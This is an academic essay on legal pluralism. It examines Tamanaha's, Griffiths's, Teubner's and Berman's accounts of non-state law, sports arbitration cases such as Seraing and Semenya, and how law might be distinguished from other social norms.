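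Disagreement about what a law requires is different from disagreement about whether it is law. The widow may say that custom, properly understood, lets her farm a plot for life, while the brothers say it gives her nothing. Both sides treat the custom as law and are arguing about its content, as lawyers do about statutes, so their dispute is not a problem for Tamanaha's position. But she may say that the rule is only what the men of the family prefer, and that the statute is the only law. If most widows in the village agree with her and most elders do not, a researcher has to decide whose opinion counts and how many people are enough.

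Tamanaha's other concepts do not settle this. He replaces "society" with "social arena", and lets researchers draw an arena's boundaries to suit their study, as long as they do so consistently. The custom might then be law in the village as a whole but not in an arena made up of its women's groups. Tamanaha could accept that result, and it may be accurate. But researchers may still rely on the most confident voices. Araújo's account of how colonial officials recorded custom from older men shows that generations of scholars and judges can mistake the view of part of a community for the view of the whole.

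### Comparing one group with another

Griffiths objects because he thinks the right definition of law depends on what one wants to find out. People inside a group use "law" to work out what they may do and what will happen if they do it. A sociologist who wants to know when people follow rules has a different question, and Griffiths thinks that using the insiders' word to answer it has often caused confusion.

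Twining shows how the confusion might arise. A researcher wants to compare law in her own country, where people use the word "law" for religious and customary rules as well as statutes, with law in another country. The other country has similar religious and customary practices, but people there use the word only for state law, perhaps because law schools teach that usage or a national academy has ruled it correct. If she follows the label, she will compare a wide range of practices at home with only statutes and courts abroad, and will report a difference in vocabulary as a large difference between the countries.

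Anthropologists had debated a similar question before. Paul Bohannan accused Max Gluckman of forcing the English idea of "the reasonable man" on the Barotse of central Africa. Gluckman's defenders replied that the phrase only illustrated the broader point that the Barotse had flexible standards which served the same purpose as the English one. "Flexible standard" is an observer's concept that belongs to neither people, so it can be used to compare them.

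Von Benda-Beckmann thinks that comparison always needs concepts of this sort. His example is marriage in West Sumatra, where *adat*, Islamic law and state law each have their own rules on whom people may marry and how they may divorce. To compare them, a scholar needs a general idea of marriage that does not come from any of the three. He wants a similarly general concept of law. He defines law, roughly, as shared ideas about how things are and ought to be that someone asserts as valid for a category of people or a territory, and that limit what those people may do. He then compares bodies of law by, for example, whether they are written down and how far knowledge of them is left to specialists. He calls Tamanaha's test a "multi-ethnocentric folk definition" because it replaces one group's bias with everybody's. He also points out that Tamanaha wrote in 2000 that usage "cannot dictate the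 construction of analytical categories", but then let usage decide what law is.

Tamanaha can reply that he uses many observers' concepts, such as institutions, sanctions and dispute processing, but does not use them to identify law. He can therefore ask how closely any body of law matches local customs and morals and how much it contributes to order. Someone who defined law as what keeps order could not discover that state law in Yap did little to keep it. This is an advantage, but it does not depend on identifying law by what people call law. Von Benda-Beckmann also leaves functions out of his definition, for much the same reason.

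I think the objection succeeds against conventional identification as a tool for comparison, though not as a way of describing a single place.

A scholar who wants to compare two districts will probably choose a subject, such as who gets a widow's land, and collect the rules on it, whatever the residents call them. Tamanaha's idea of community law helps here because it lists such subjects, so the scholar has little need for the label "law".

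### A theory of law, or none

Tamanaha developed the position further in *A Realistic Theory of Law* (2017), where he says that law is whatever social groups conventionally call "law". The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer shares his doubts about finding features that all law must have. But in *Lawness*, Schauer suggests a different conclusion from Tamanaha's evidence. If the things people call law are as varied as Tamanaha shows, and have no property in common, a theory of law may not be possible. Schauer doesn't regard this as a disaster. He values Tamanaha's historical and anthropological material for its insights, and quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who said he cared nothing for systems, "only the insights".

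Schauer also worries that Tamanaha counts so much as law, across so many times and places, that we may lose sight of how law differs from other social phenomena. He proposes that scholars start from a typical case, the legal system of a modern industrial democracy, with its trained lawyers, organised rules and means of coercion, and describe other systems by how closely they resemble it, which he calls their "lawness". International law has a good deal of lawness, though it lacks an elaborate and effective system of coercion. Schauer doubts there is more to say about whether it is "really" law.

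This avoids many fruitless arguments, but it brings back the bias that Tamanaha set out to remove. The elders who hear the widow's case have no law degrees and no written code, so their custom would have little lawness, while the American system in Yap would have had a great deal. Schauer admits that his typical case is provincial and that other cultures might choose another. The villagers might choose a gathering of people who know the family and the land, and the court in the capital might not resemble that very closely.

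## Global legal pluralism

Until the 1990s, legal pluralism was studied mainly by anthropologists and sociologists. Lawyers working on treaties, trade and European integration then took it up because they kept encountering disputes in which two courts or rule-makers each had a good claim to make the final decision and no higher body had authority over both.

### Courts with no common superior

The best-known example of global legal pluralism is the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In 2001, the United Nations put him on a list of people it suspected of supporting al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets to comply. Kadi had no real chance to see or answer the evidence. In 2008, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, annulled the EU measure as it applied to him because it violated rights that EU law guarantees. The court had no power over the UN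 Security Council and did not claim any. So the UN still required states to freeze Kadi's money, but EU law forbade them to do it the way they had.

The EU faces a similar uncertainty over which court has the last word. The Court of Justice has held since 1964 that what is now EU law prevails over the law of the member states. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepts this only within limits it draws from the German constitution, and in 1993 it claimed the power to decide whether EU institutions had exceeded the powers Germany gave them. Each court can justify having the last word, the Court of Justice by relying on the treaties and the German court by relying on the constitution.

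In the early 2000s, many international lawyers hoped that the world's legal regimes were growing into a single constitutional order with a hierarchy of norms. Klabbers and Palombella, in *Situating Inter-Legality*, think this hope faded mainly because its supporters assumed that the whole world was converging on the same values. Courts continued to disagree, as when Italy's Constitutional Court refused to give effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice that conflicted with Italian principles on access to justice.

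Other rules that cross borders do not come from treaties or legislatures. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets banking standards as guidelines. The International Organization for Standardization and the Forest Stewardship Council write standards that companies in many countries follow. Lawyers traditionally traced the authority of international law to the consent of states, but Klabbers and Palombella point out that this could not explain why such standards carry so much weight.

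### Teubner: merchants' law without a state

In *Global Bukowina*, named after the province where Ehrlich taught, Teubner (1997) offered an explanation of how rules could be law without a state behind them. He thought Ehrlich had been wrong about Austria but would prove right about the world, because business, science and technology had become global much faster than politics had. He expected these fields to produce their own law, since there was no effective world legislature. Ehrlich's living law grew out of the shared life of a community, but this law would not, so Teubner wanted pluralists to turn "from groups to discourses", meaning specialised networks of communication such as those of bankers or engineers.

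Teubner's main example was *lex mercatoria*, or merchants' law, which consists of the standard contracts, trade practices and arbitration awards that govern much international business. Lawyers had argued about it since the 1960s. Some, mainly French, thought it was a legal order independent of any state. Their opponents, mainly British and American, called it a phantom because they thought a contract is binding only if some national law makes it so. Teubner thought both sides relied on outdated legal theory.

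In Teubner's account, a legal order consists of communications, and a communication is legal if it sorts conduct into legal and illegal. An importer who tells a supplier "you shipped late and I lost money" is making an economic complaint. If she says that he had no right to ship late under their contract, she is using the legal code. Teubner preferred this test to Griffiths's idea of law as social control because he thought that idea covered everything that influences behaviour, including office routines and market power. Under his test, a big buyer that gets its way by threatening to go elsewhere has not invoked law. For merchants' law, Teubner added a second condition, that people claim global validity for their rules rather than validity under a national law.

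Teubner and Tamanaha both let the participants determine what is law, but Tamanaha looks at what they call "law" and Teubner looks at how they argue. Traders who have never called their rules "law" could therefore still have a legal order on Teubner's test.

It is harder to see how a contract could create the law that makes it binding. Two parties who write "we agree that this agreement is valid" have added nothing to its validity. Teubner argues that businesses hide this circularity by spreading it over several institutions. Suppose a grain traders' association drafts a standard contract. Some clauses cover delivery, while others set out who interprets those clauses and how to settle disputes, so the contract contains both primary and secondary rules in Hart's sense. The contract refers back to the association's earlier model terms and forward to arbitrators' future decisions. It also sends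 disputes to a panel that the association runs, an arrangement known as "closed circuit arbitration". The panel judges whether the contract is valid, although its own authority comes from the contract. Its awards gradually become a body of official law that governs new contracts.

Critics pointed out that merchants often rely on national courts to enforce arbitration awards. Teubner replied that if traders claim worldwide validity for their rules, it does not matter whose courts do the enforcing. The legal theorists Bogdandy and Dellavalle require more. They hold that anyone who presents merchants' law as an autonomous order has to show that it is not systematically related to any state's legal system and does not depend on one to work. Teubner's reply does not meet this test, because it shows at most that traders can have their own law while using state courts. Teubner himself expected global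 law to stay so close to the businesses it governed that outside interests would influence it easily, and he expected due process to be weak.

### The Court of Arbitration for Sport

In *Breaking Frames*, Teubner (2002) argued that pluralism had become a problem for practising lawyers as well as sociologists, because the hierarchy of national constitutions no longer contained private regimes. Sport is a good example of how far these regimes now operate outside that hierarchy.

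The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) belongs to no state. The International Olympic Committee set it up in Lausanne, Switzerland, in 1984. Its panels, usually of three arbitrators, decide disputes about doping, transfers, discipline and eligibility. A separate council has run CAS since 1994, after Swiss judges noted its close links with the Olympic committee.

Most of the rules that CAS applies come from sports federations such as FIFA, the private association based in Zurich that governs football. The Court of Justice of the European Union described how FIFA's rules come to bind players in *Royal Football Club Seraing SA v Fédération internationale de football association* (2025). More than 200 national associations belong to FIFA. To join, an association must promise to obey FIFA's rules and decisions, accept the authority of CAS, and make its own leagues, clubs and players do the same.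 CAS applies FIFA's regulations first and Swiss law in addition. FIFA's statutes forbid people to take football disputes to ordinary courts unless FIFA's regulations provide for it, and they require associations to punish anyone who does.

Athletes may sign an agreement to arbitrate, but they have little choice. In 2018, in a case brought by the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein, the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, found that she had to either accept arbitration or stop earning her living from her sport. In *Seraing*, the EU court likewise held that federations impose arbitration on athletes and clubs, whatever they have signed. It accepted that federations may have good reasons, since a single tribunal can treat everyone in a sport alike.

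That case began in January 2015, when the Belgian club RFC Seraing raised €300,000 by selling Doyen, an investment company in Malta, 30 percent of its economic rights in three players. Doyen would receive a share of the fee if, for example, another club bought one of the players. FIFA had adopted a ban on such deals the month before. The ban took effect on 1 May, and in July the club sold Doyen a share in a fourth player. FIFA's disciplinary committee barred Seraing from registering players for four consecutive registration periods and fined it 150,000 Swiss francs. CAS and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court both upheld the sanctions, according to the EU court's press release, *Football* (2025).

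FIFA can enforce a ban like this without the police, because football's own officials can refuse to register the players. An appeal to CAS does not normally suspend the penalty. Officials can also carry out rulings about results. In November 2026, CAS awarded Senegal the Africa Cup of Nations title on appeal, according to Euronews' *CAS awards Senegal AFCON title after successful appeal* (2026). But collecting a debt from someone who has left the sport may require a state court. The New York Convention of 1958 requires states to recognise foreign arbitration awards, but allows them to refuse if an award conflicts with their public policy, meaning the basic principles of their legal system.

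Only the Swiss Federal Supreme Court can annul an award of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), and only on narrow grounds. The South African runner Caster Semenya challenged World Athletics rules that required some women with differences of sex development to lower their testosterone to compete in certain events. CAS upheld the rules in 2019, and the Swiss court rejected her challenge to that award in 2020, according to the American Society of International Law. She then took Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights. *Article 6 in International Sports Arbitration* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) explains that she could not bring the case against World Athletics because it is not directly subject to the European Convention on Human Rights.

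Semenya won part of her case in July 2025. According to White & Case's *European Court of Human Rights delivers final ruling*, the judges held that the Swiss court should have examined her challenge with particular rigour, because CAS arbitration is compulsory and her fundamental civil rights were at stake. OII Europe's *Semenya v. Switzerland* (2025) reports that they declined to consider her privacy and discrimination complaints because these had no territorial link to Switzerland. The judgment therefore left the testosterone rules in place.

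Three weeks later, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Seraing* that Belgian judges had been wrong to treat the CAS award as final and so not consider whether FIFA's ban was compatible with EU law. If a dispute concerns sport as an economic activity in the EU, a court in a member state must be able to check the award against EU public policy, which includes competition law and the free movement of workers, services and capital. The national court can rely on the facts as CAS found them, but it must be able to review how CAS interpreted and applied EU law. It must also be able to grant temporary relief, and must disregard any national or sporting rule that prevents such review or relief. The Swiss court's review was not enough, because Swiss judges cannot refer questions of EU law to the EU court.

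Boddin (2025), in *The CJEU’s Decision in Case C-600/23 Royal Seraing Football Club*, notes that the court did not adopt the full review of sports arbitration that its Advocate General had called for. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* objects that even the narrower ruling invites courts to interfere outside the usual procedures for annulling and enforcing awards. This could harm federations, because a sport loses much of the benefit of a single tribunal if a transfer rule is rejected in Belgium but upheld in Brazil.

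A dispute about ice hockey in late 2026 showed the limits of the power of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). The council of the International Ice Hockey Federation (IIHF) had excluded Russian teams from the 2026–27 season on security grounds. The federation's disciplinary board annulled the decision in May, but the council excluded the teams again in June. On 30 October, CAS (2026) ordered the federation to admit Russian teams to five championships. The panel held that only substantiated security concerns could justify excluding athletes of a particular nationality, and that the federation had not produced enough evidence.

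The federation disagreed but said it would comply, according to Sportsnet's *Russia must be allowed to return to international hockey, court rules* (2026). The first of the five tournaments was due to start in Canada on 26 December. Canada's government then said it would not let the Russian team play, as Meduza's *A sports court ordered Russia’s return to international hockey* (2026) reports. In mid-November, the federation confirmed that Russia would be absent, citing the Canadian restrictions, according to TSN's *IIHF confirms Russia has been barred from participation at 2027 World Juniors* (2026). Ten days later, it said it would challenge the award in the Swiss court because two of the three arbitrators might have links to Russia, as Federalna's *Međunarodna hokejaška federacija ulaže žalbu na odluku CAS-a o povratku ruskih ekipa* (2026) reports.

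The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) could overrule the hockey federation but not Canada, which controls its own borders. The federation disliked the ruling but first promised to obey it, and later looked for a legal way to overturn it. Teubner would recognise a legal order here, because the parties argued about what hockey's rules allowed. But sport would fail Bogdandy and Dellavalle's test, since CAS applies Swiss law and a Swiss court can annul its awards, so Moore's term "semi-autonomous" describes sport better.

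### Berman: procedures instead of a final ranking

In *Global Legal Pluralism* (2012), the American law professor Paul Schiff Berman recommends procedures that allow judges to take another community's rules seriously without always giving way to them, because people belong to several communities at once and more than one of these may have a reasonable claim to govern what they do. He thinks courts should stop looking for a permanent ranking of legal orders. He also rejects both the idea that each state should simply apply its own law within its borders and the hope that everyone will eventually share one set of rules.

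One procedure is conditional deference. In 1986, Germany's Constitutional Court said it would not review EU measures against German basic rights so long as the EU court protected those rights to a comparable standard. Another is the margin of appreciation, the room that the European Court of Human Rights leaves national authorities to decide how to meet a common standard. The court usually allows more room where European states have no common view. A third is the hybrid tribunal, in which judges from different systems sit together. The United Nations and the government of Sierra Leone agreed in 2002 to create a special court for crimes committed in the country's civil war. Each appointed some of the judges, and the court could apply international law and parts of Sierra Leonean law.

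Berman sees an advantage in having several tribunals that can hear the same question, because someone who loses in one may still be heard in another, and each tribunal can learn from the others' mistakes. Semenya's case supports him up to a point. She lost before CAS and the Swiss court and then partly won at the European Court of Human Rights. But this took six years, and she ended up without a ruling from that court on whether the testosterone rules violated her rights.

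A more basic difficulty is that every procedure belongs to some legal order. In *Seraing*, the EU court left the facts to CAS and kept questions of public policy for judges in the EU. FIFA could argue about where to draw this line, but the EU court drew it. Berman can reply that the line is provisional and that the other side can respond. The court mentions one possible response in its judgment, which is for a federation to move its arbitration to a tribunal whose awards people can challenge directly in an EU court.

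Tamanaha reports in *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations* that Berman concedes his approach is not fully pluralist because it disallows illiberal values. If a judge considers the brothers' custom illiberal because it gives a widow nothing, deference will not help them much. Berman may be right to set this limit, but it means that he ranks some values above others before the procedure begins. He also declines to define law, and has found it even in the way strangers wait in line, so his theory gives a judge little help in deciding whose rules deserve deference.

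### Entangled norms and the case at hand

Nico Krisch, an international lawyer, studies how people connect different bodies of norms when they argue. In *Framing Entangled Legalities beyond the State* (2021), he calls norms entangled if litigants, judges or others make claims that link them, but the norms do not belong to a common legal order. Norms that nobody links are separate, and norms that people widely accept as part of one order are integrated. Entanglement lies between the two and comes in degrees. In medieval France, for example, royal courts applied only the local customs they thought reasonable, and often took guidance from Church law or the Roman law taught at universities.

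Santos looked for the mixing of legal orders in people's minds and everyday lives. Krisch looks at what people say about how norms relate, which is easier to document, and he thinks such statements change the law. In *Seraing*, for example, the judges linked FIFA's statutes, Swiss arbitration and EU law, and a CAS award that Belgian judges had treated as final became open to review. But a study of arguments may miss other kinds of power. In the hockey dispute, Canada could keep the Russian team out without persuading anyone about how its immigration rules related to the rules of the sport.

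Klabbers and Palombella use Santos's term "interlegality", which they spell "inter-legality", in a different sense, to help judges who face conflicts between legal orders. When rules from two legal orders apply to one case and lead to different results, judges often ask which order ranks higher. Klabbers and Palombella want them to start from the case instead, treat all the rules that actually govern it as relevant law, and look for the outcome that best accounts for the reasons behind each rule. They regard this as legal reasoning, not as political bargaining or an appeal to natural law. They also argue that litigants would have less reason to shop around for a favourable court if every court considered all the relevant rules.

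In the widow's case, a judge who followed this advice would consider the custom, the statute, the United Nations declaration and the convention on discrimination together. He might reach the kind of compromise the elders favour, such as giving her a plot for life. But if parliament passed the statute to spare widows such compromises, this outcome would defeat the statute's purpose. Klabbers and Palombella admit that inter-legality is not a set of principles that yields good answers. Two careful judges could consider the same rules and still disagree about whether the widow should own the land.

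### A new subject with old names?

Scholars often describe global legal pluralism as the third wave of a single movement, after studies of colonies and then of industrial societies. Ralf Michaels, who explains law by how legal orders recognise one another, argues that globalization raises many of the problems earlier pluralists described. State law coexists with other legal orders, and there is no higher standpoint from which to reconcile them.

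Tamanaha rejects this history in *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations*. He thinks the three waves are separate subjects that share little except the words "law" and "pluralism". Colonial pluralism was about diversity, because the state's written law and the villagers' unwritten customs came from different traditions and reflected different worldviews. Global pluralism is about multiplicity, because there are many international regimes, but nearly all are Western in origin, with written rules and tribunals that any lawyer would find familiar. The scholars also have different aims. Anthropologists studied what happened to people who lived under contrasting laws, and Griffiths wanted a science of society, while most global pluralists are law professors who want to map and reconcile rules. Tamanaha concludes that the older work has minimal relevance to the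 new.

Sports arbitration supports much of what he says. A Belgian judge who knows nothing about football can read FIFA's statutes and follow the procedure, whereas a British judge in the Gold Coast needed witnesses to tell him what the custom was. Seraing and FIFA disagreed about whether a club may sell a share of a player's transfer fee, but they had much the same idea of what a contract is.

Twining is more cautious about whether the older studies are relevant. Tamanaha quotes Twining's verdict that the literature on global legal pluralism is "little better than a morass", but Twining did not conclude that the older studies were irrelevant. He found it difficult to give any coherent answer, because scholars had applied the idea of legal pluralism to so many different situations. The older studies may help with some of those situations and not with others.

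Global pluralists can accept much of Tamanaha's history. Teubner wrote that the theory needed "another turn" to deal with global law, and Krisch agrees that the connections between the three phases are not always clear-cut. But global pluralists can reply that some problems arise wherever legal orders meet, even when the orders are similar. Colonial judges refused to enforce customs they found repugnant, and Belgian judges may now have to decide whether a CAS award offends EU public policy. In both situations, judges accept another order's decisions up to a limit set by their own. Historians know that such limits can change the other order's rules, so it is worth studying whether CAS panels begin to write their awards with the EU court in mind.

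Tamanaha's own example of the land dispute also involves both diversity and multiplicity, which makes the two subjects hard to keep apart. The custom and the statute come from very different traditions, and each side also cites a United Nations document. The distinction still helps in judging a proposed remedy. Berman's procedures work best when tribunals can read and answer one another's judgments, as the courts in the *Seraing* case could, but village elders seldom write their judgments down.

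## Where law ends and other norms begin

If law does not have to come from a state, something else must distinguish it from manners, morals and household rules. Scholars have proposed many criteria, but critics of strong pluralism argue that each one either includes rules that nobody would call law or excludes rules that plainly are law. They conclude that strong pluralists cannot define what they are studying.

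Merry, though sympathetic to the field, asked in 1988, "Where do we stop speaking of law and find ourselves simply describing social life?" She found that once legal centralism was rejected, calling all non-state ordering "law" confused the analysis. She attributed part of the difficulty to the variety of normative orders. She did not propose a boundary, but she insisted that state law is fundamentally different because it exercises the state's coercive power and monopolises the symbolic power associated with state authority. Woodman replied that this is a tautology, since state law has the state's authority by definition. If she meant that state law is more effective, he thought the claim highly questionable and any difference at most one of degree.

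In 1993, Tamanaha argued against the whole concept of legal pluralism on the grounds that anyone who admits non-state law will end up counting all social control as law. Legal pluralism requires at least two legal orders, so researchers must be able to tell what counts as a legal order. He called this difficulty the "Malinowski problem", after Malinowski's broad definition of law based on claims and duties.

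The hardest example is the queue, which Berman counts as law. The rule at a bus stop is that people board in the order they arrived. Everyone knows it, and a man who pushes in can expect glares and perhaps a sharp remark. The others would say that they had a right to their places and that he had a duty to go to the back, which is roughly all that Malinowski's definition requires. Yet hardly anyone would say he had broken the law. In *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law’s Foundations*, Tamanaha quotes Berman as conceding that, given how broadly pluralists understand law, global legal pluralism may not properly be "legal" at all.

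### Law as what keeps order

Ehrlich and the early Griffiths both defined law by its function of keeping a group in order. Tamanaha explains that such definitions are so broad because customs, morals, habits and the hope of future favours all help to keep a family or a business partnership in order, so they would count all of these as law.

The philosopher Morris Cohen complained that Ehrlich had not clearly distinguished law from customs and morals. Griffiths agreed that Ehrlich lacked an independent test of "the legal", but his own definition of law as self-regulation did not provide one either. It also covers a bus queue, which regulates itself for a short time. Griffiths accepted this consequence and wrote that "all social control is more or less legal".

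Defining law by its function can also exclude too much. As von Benda-Beckmann points out, law often creates conflicts as well as resolving them. The brothers in the widow's village might have taken the fields without any dispute if parliament had never passed the inheritance statute. If law is whatever keeps order in the village, a statute that has so far only started quarrels is not law there, and no judge would accept that. Defining law as whatever aims at order would avoid this problem, but it would again count the rules of a queue as law, because the people who enforce them also aim at order.

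### Law as institutions that apply rules

In a 1981 article, "Justice in Many Rooms", Marc Galanter distinguished law from other norms by how a group organises its rules. He built on Hart's account and held that law involves a second layer of control, norms about how to apply norms. If a dormitory bans smoking, for example, a rule that a disciplinary panel decides who has broken the ban belongs to this second layer. Galanter found law of this kind in universities, sports leagues, housing developments and hospitals.

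The Italian jurist Santi Romano went further a century ago. He held that every institution is a legal order, and vice versa. According to *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations*, this meant that factories, political parties, prisons, churches, families and criminal gangs were legal orders, as well as states. In a recent essay, Raz likewise found law in the rules of voluntary associations and corporations, and even in "very transient phenomena, like neighbourhood gangs", provided the institutions concerned are themselves subject to rules. In this sense, he wrote, the rules of the Roman Republic and of the University of Wales are both legal systems. Raz must have been using the term more loosely than in his earlier work, where the officials of a legal system claim authority over every kind of behaviour, which no university does.

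Under these definitions, a university clearly has law. A student accused of plagiarism may go before a panel, answer the evidence and appeal, all under written rules. Someone studying whether accused people get a fair hearing would do well to compare such panels with courts, whether or not she calls the panels' rules law.

Whether a gang has law depends on how it is run. If the leader beats anyone who annoys him, the gang has no institution subject to rules. It might pass Raz's test if it had settled rules about who may order a beating and for what offence, and if the leader had to follow them too. Many people will still refuse to call this law, probably because the word sounds respectable, but that is a poor reason for a researcher to ignore the similarity to state law.

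A definition by form seems to exclude the bus queue, because it has no panel. But Griffiths doubts that Hart's secondary rules exist only where there are officials. He imagines a religious group disagreeing about whether its rule against men wearing hats in church applies on a particular occasion. The members will cite precedent, sacred texts, the opinions of respected people and the temperature of the church, and they may ask whether the priest should decide. They are using rules about rules before any official has spoken. People in a queue do something similar when they argue about whether a woman can hold a place for her friend.

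The definition can therefore exclude the queue only if it requires distinct officials or tribunals. But that requirement also excludes the Trobriand obligations that Malinowski studied and the favours that governed the New York dress trade, because no third party judged disputes about them. Strong pluralists developed their theories partly to draw attention to such rules.

Tamanaha thinks both kinds of definition simply relabel familiar things. He points out that Google carries out the European Union's "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask a search engine to remove links about them. By 2021, Google had ruled on more than 845,000 requests and removed 45 percent of the links. He would say that a private company is performing a legal function, and he sees no need to call the company's own rules law. His own test, what people conventionally identify as law, would normally exclude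 the queue, but only because people don't usually call it law. A researcher could not use this test to learn how Google's decisions differ from a court's.

### A committee and an assembly

Richard Schwartz's well-known study of two farming settlements in Israel shows how hard it is in practice to separate law from other norms. Schwartz did the fieldwork in 1949 and 1950 and published his results in 1954. In *Law in the Kibbutz*, Shapiro reappraised the study two decades later, using the records of Degania Aleph, a kibbutz he had belonged to since 1955.

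One of Schwartz's settlements was a kvutza, or kibbutz, where people owned property collectively. They worked in sight of one another, ate every meal in a communal dining room and shared showers. The other was a moshav, a cooperative village with private property and separate family households. Schwartz defined legal control as control by "specialized functionaries" to whom a group has given that task. The moshav had a Judicial Committee, which heard cases such as a claim for damage caused by joy-riding, so he concluded that it had legal control. He classed control in the kvutza as informal because he thought public opinion was its only sanction. He argued that the moshav needed law because disapproval worked less well among people who saw less of each other.

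Griffiths found two faults in this analysis. The first was the word "specialized". The members of the Judicial Committee were farmers, and nothing suggests that they had special training in judging. The settlement's rules set them apart by giving them a distinct role, which they could perform only at certain times and by certain procedures. Griffiths calls this differentiation, meaning that a group has secondary rules that create distinct roles for particular tasks. He gives the example of school hallways, where control is less differentiated if teachers keep order as they walk between classes than if the school hires security guards.

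The second fault was more serious, because the kvutza had differentiated control too. One of its committees mainly organised the settlement's affairs but also dealt with people's behaviour. More importantly, its General Assembly of nearly all the adults occasionally expelled someone, which was the most drastic punishment either settlement had. The members could do this only when they met as the Assembly, just as the moshav's farmers could judge a case only when they sat as the Judicial Committee. If we take Schwartz's definition literally, both settlements had legal control, and the difference he was trying to explain did not exist.

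Schwartz had come close to admitting this himself. Shapiro found a 1957 paper, based on the same fieldwork, in which Schwartz wrote that the moshav's committee stated the local law and passed judgment on offenders. He added that in the kvutza this function was "reserved for the Assembly".

*Law in the Kibbutz* (Schwartz 1976), a reply to Shapiro, defended the original distinction. Schwartz said that the Assembly was a general body and that none of the kvutza's committees existed specifically to punish people. The committees preferred to solve disputes by rearranging work or living conditions, and ideas such as guilt and innocence were foreign to them. These are real differences from a court, but Schwartz concluded that the kvutza lacked formal legal control "at least relative to the moshav—if not absolutely". He also described some later developments in kibbutzim as "transitional" towards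 law, including a case in which teenagers who had damaged a tractor in an April Fool's prank had to attend a hearing before a representative of the Education Committee. A transition towards law implies intermediate stages, so by 1976 Schwartz was already treating law as a matter of degree.

The later history of the settlements also suggests that having a judicial committee was a poor test of whether a settlement had law. According to Shapiro, only four of more than 400 moshavim still had one by the 1970s. In a typical moshav, the Executive Committee had taken over disputes about village affairs and could impose penalties. One moshav elected a Judicial Committee and required everyone to bring their quarrels to it. When a member went to the police anyway, the Executive Committee fined him, though the national Moshav Movement reversed the fine because he had a right to go to the police. A researcher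 who counted judicial committees would have reported that law had almost vanished from the moshavim, even though other committees were still judging and fining people.

### A scale in place of a line

Griffiths concludes that scholars should ask how differentiated a group's social control is, rather than whether it is differentiated enough to be law. He describes a scale that runs from an imaginary zero, below even the facial expressions and pointed silences of everyday life, towards infinite differentiation. The legislatures and courts of a modern state are near the upper end.

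Earlier definitions of law can then go on the scale according to how much differentiation each requires. Ehrlich and Malinowski are at the low end because they required only that people in a group enforce its rules socially. Pospisil is next because he looked for an authority whose decisions people follow. Definitions that require differentiated institutions are higher, including Schwartz's and that of Max Weber, who required a staff ready to coerce others. Definitions that require a state, such as the American sociologist Donald Black's "governmental social control", are at the top.

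Griffiths gives three arguments for using a scale rather than a cut-off. The first is that differentiation has no natural break, like the freezing point of water, at which control becomes legal. Any cut-off is therefore arbitrary, and he suspects that scholars usually choose one that fits what their own culture calls law. The second is that a cut-off puts dissimilar groups in the same class. Schwartz's definition classes the moshav with the State of Israel, and the highly organised kvutza with the passengers on a cruise ship. Third, Griffiths thinks that if social life varies continuously, the concepts in theories about it should too.

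His main example of such a theory concerns "relational distance", roughly how little people depend on one another, and predicts that control will be more differentiated where people are more distant. A cut-off would limit the theory to explaining why some groups have law and others do not, while a scale lets it also explain smaller differences, such as those between local merchants who meet face to face and multinational corporations. The scale also makes the theory easier to refute, because researchers can test it on any group.

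A single scale of differentiation measures how a group organises control but leaves out much else, including how well that control works. A religious court with trained judges and elaborate procedures would rank well above the Trobriand obligations that islanders generally kept, even if most believers ignored its rulings. Von Benda-Beckmann's list of points of comparison also covers some of what the scale omits, such as what people think gives the law its authority and how far its rules are mandatory or optional.

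The lack of a sharp boundary is also less damaging to strong pluralism than its critics suggest. Researchers can study children even though there is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult. Galanter proposed that researchers exclude control below a certain level of differentiation and choose the level to suit their purpose. Griffiths is right that this is risky when an explanation depends on the cut-off, because Schwartz's result would have changed if he had drawn the line slightly lower. But elders who hear land disputes by a recognised procedure differ greatly from people keeping order in a bus queue, and the existence of borderline cases does not show that the elders' village has no law.

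### Griffiths gives up the word

When Griffiths dropped the word "law" from his theory, he proposed replacing "legal pluralism" with "normative pluralism" or "pluralism in social control". *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations* praises his integrity and calls this a "stunning reversal", which Tamanaha attributes to the problem of over-breadth.

Over-breadth is only part of Griffiths's 2017 explanation. He had long accepted that all social control is more or less legal. He also objects that the word "law" carries ideas about how people *ought* to maintain order, and that no definition can remove them. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's description of words as "trailing clouds of etymology". He thinks sociologists can find out when people follow rules without deciding which rules are legal. He adds that "legal pluralism" is redundant, because people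 nearly always belong to several groups whose rules overlap and compete.

Griffiths then had to distinguish rules from everything else. He defines a rule as an expectation that members of a group have of each other's behaviour and can back with a socially approved sanction, even one as mild as a raised eyebrow. A man who makes it a rule to brush his teeth for five minutes every morning does not have a rule in this sense, because it is his own and not a group's. A beach sign that reads "No swimming: sharks!" does not state a rule either, because the reason to stay out of the water is the sharks. Griffiths also requires that people be able to argue about a rule and imagine it being different, so he doubts that chimpanzees have rules. The bus queue easily meets these conditions, so he can study queues and courts with the same concepts, and Berman's example is no longer a problem for him.

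But the new name leaves Griffiths without an argument against the legal centralists. Few of them would deny that villages, trades and factories have norms. A lawyer who rejected everything in the 1986 article could accept "normative pluralism" without changing his mind about anything. Griffiths may have thought this loss acceptable, since his research on when people obey rules does not depend on winning that argument.

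### Keeping the word, refusing it, or leaving it open

Woodman accepts that no boundary separates law from other norms, but he still uses the word "law" for a continuum that runs from the clearest state law to "the vaguest forms of informal social control". He admits that this conclusion is inconvenient but thinks it would be unscientific to invent a line that matches no factual difference. Researchers can still choose a manageable topic within the continuum, as anthropologists of law have always done. Participants at a 1981 conference had already reached a similar view. Merry reports that they debated the term "folk law" and decided that it does not name a type of law distinct from state law. They preferred to speak of a continuum in how far people organise and differentiate the making and applying of norms.

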